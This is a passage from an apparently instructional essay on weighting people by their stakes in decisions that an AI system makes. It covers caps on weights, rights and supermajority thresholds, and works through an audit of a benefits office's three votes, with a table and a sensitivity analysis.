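A cap on weights limits the damage an overstated stake can do. If nobody's weight can exceed 100, the other 900 people win. But a cap also reduces the weight of people whose large stakes are real. In the housing vote, each of the 10 renters has 100 times as much at stake as each of the 90 owners. If a renter's weight were capped at 5 times an owner's, the renters would lose by 50 points to 90.

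More generally, if everyone in the majority has a weight of 1 and everyone in the minority has the maximum weight c, the minority wins only if its share of the group is larger than

1 / (1 + c).

If a person's weight is capped at 10 times anyone else's, a minority of less than about 9% always loses to a united majority, however much it has at stake. In a system used by a million people, 1,000 people on dialysis would be outvoted in this way under any ordinary cap. A developer should therefore choose a cap by working out which minorities would always be outvoted under it.

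Rights protect such small groups better, because they remove options before anyone votes. A hospital could refuse to consider any schedule that leaves a dialysis patient without treatment. Angell and Huseby similarly hold that equal moral worth rules out sacrificing some people's vital interests for the benefit of others, except in extreme cases. Rights also work when the stakes are hard to measure, but a developer can't turn every serious interest into a right, because that would soon leave no options.

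Changing the majority a proposal needs is another way to protect minorities without giving anyone a larger vote. In an experiment reported in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, participants chose this threshold before they knew whether they would gain or lose. On average, they adjusted it to how lopsided the gains and losses were, and their rules could achieve more of the possible welfare than simple majority voting. A designer who does the same has to know which side has the large stakes, because a high threshold that lets renters block a proposal that harms them would also let owners block the new housing.

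### Auditing a set of decisions

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to handle claims and weights its 200 claimants by their stake in three questions about how the system works. The table shows the number of people on each side multiplied by the estimated stake per person, with the range of plausible totals in brackets.

| Proposal | In favour | Against | Result | Worst case for the winner |
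|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a telephone line | 20 × 12 = 240 (160 to 360) | 180 × 0.5 = 90 (36 to 144) | Passes | 160 to 144, still passes |
| Pay weekly, not monthly | 60 × 3 = 180 (120 to 300) | 140 × 1 = 140 (70 to 210) | Passes | 120 to 210, fails |
| Stop payments automatically when a form is late | 170 × 1 = 170 (153 to 204) | 30 × 4 = 120 (90 to 150) | Passes | 153 to 150, still passes |

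The office should start by publishing the stakes it used, where they came from, and any cap or filter it applied. Figures for individuals could reveal an illness or a debt, so it should publish only group figures and show each claimant only her own.

Next, it should vary the stakes within their plausible ranges. With two options, this takes only one calculation, with the winning side's stakes at their lowest plausible values and the losing side's at their highest. If the winner still wins, no other combination within those ranges can change the result.

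The office should then report which decisions change. The decision on weekly payments does, so the office shouldn't present the 180 to 140 result as settled. It could avoid the vote by letting each claimant choose how often to be paid. The telephone line passes even in the worst case, although 90% of claimants voted against it.

After that, the office should list whom it left out and why. Farzulla argues that anyone who weights people by stake has to defend the rule for deciding who is affected, and shouldn't just use whoever appears in a convenient dataset. The office's database contains only claimants. Suppose the 30 people who struggle with forms have 15 children in total, and each child would lose 5 points if the payments stopped. The total against automatic stops rises from 120 to 195, more than the 170 in favour, so the proposal fails. Varying the original stakes could not have revealed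 this, because the children weren't in the table.

Finally, people need a way to contest their weight before a decision takes effect. Suppose 20 of the 60 claimants who want weekly payments show that they take out expensive loans at the end of every month. The office raises its estimate of each of these claimants' stakes from 2–5 points to 7–9. The lowest plausible total in favour is now 40 × 2 + 20 × 7 = 220, which is more than the highest total against, so weekly payments pass.

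Appeals give claimants another reason to exaggerate, so they should require some evidence, and someone outside the office should judge them. Claimants should also be able to challenge the figures for other groups, since a weight that is too high for one group harms everyone else. If few people appeal, the office shouldn't assume that the weights are right. Farzulla notes that resistance can be low because people can't leave or because opposing a decision would harm them, and someone who depends on the office for her rent may be afraid to complain. The office can check by choosing some claimants at random, including people who have never complained, and reviewing their figures with them.
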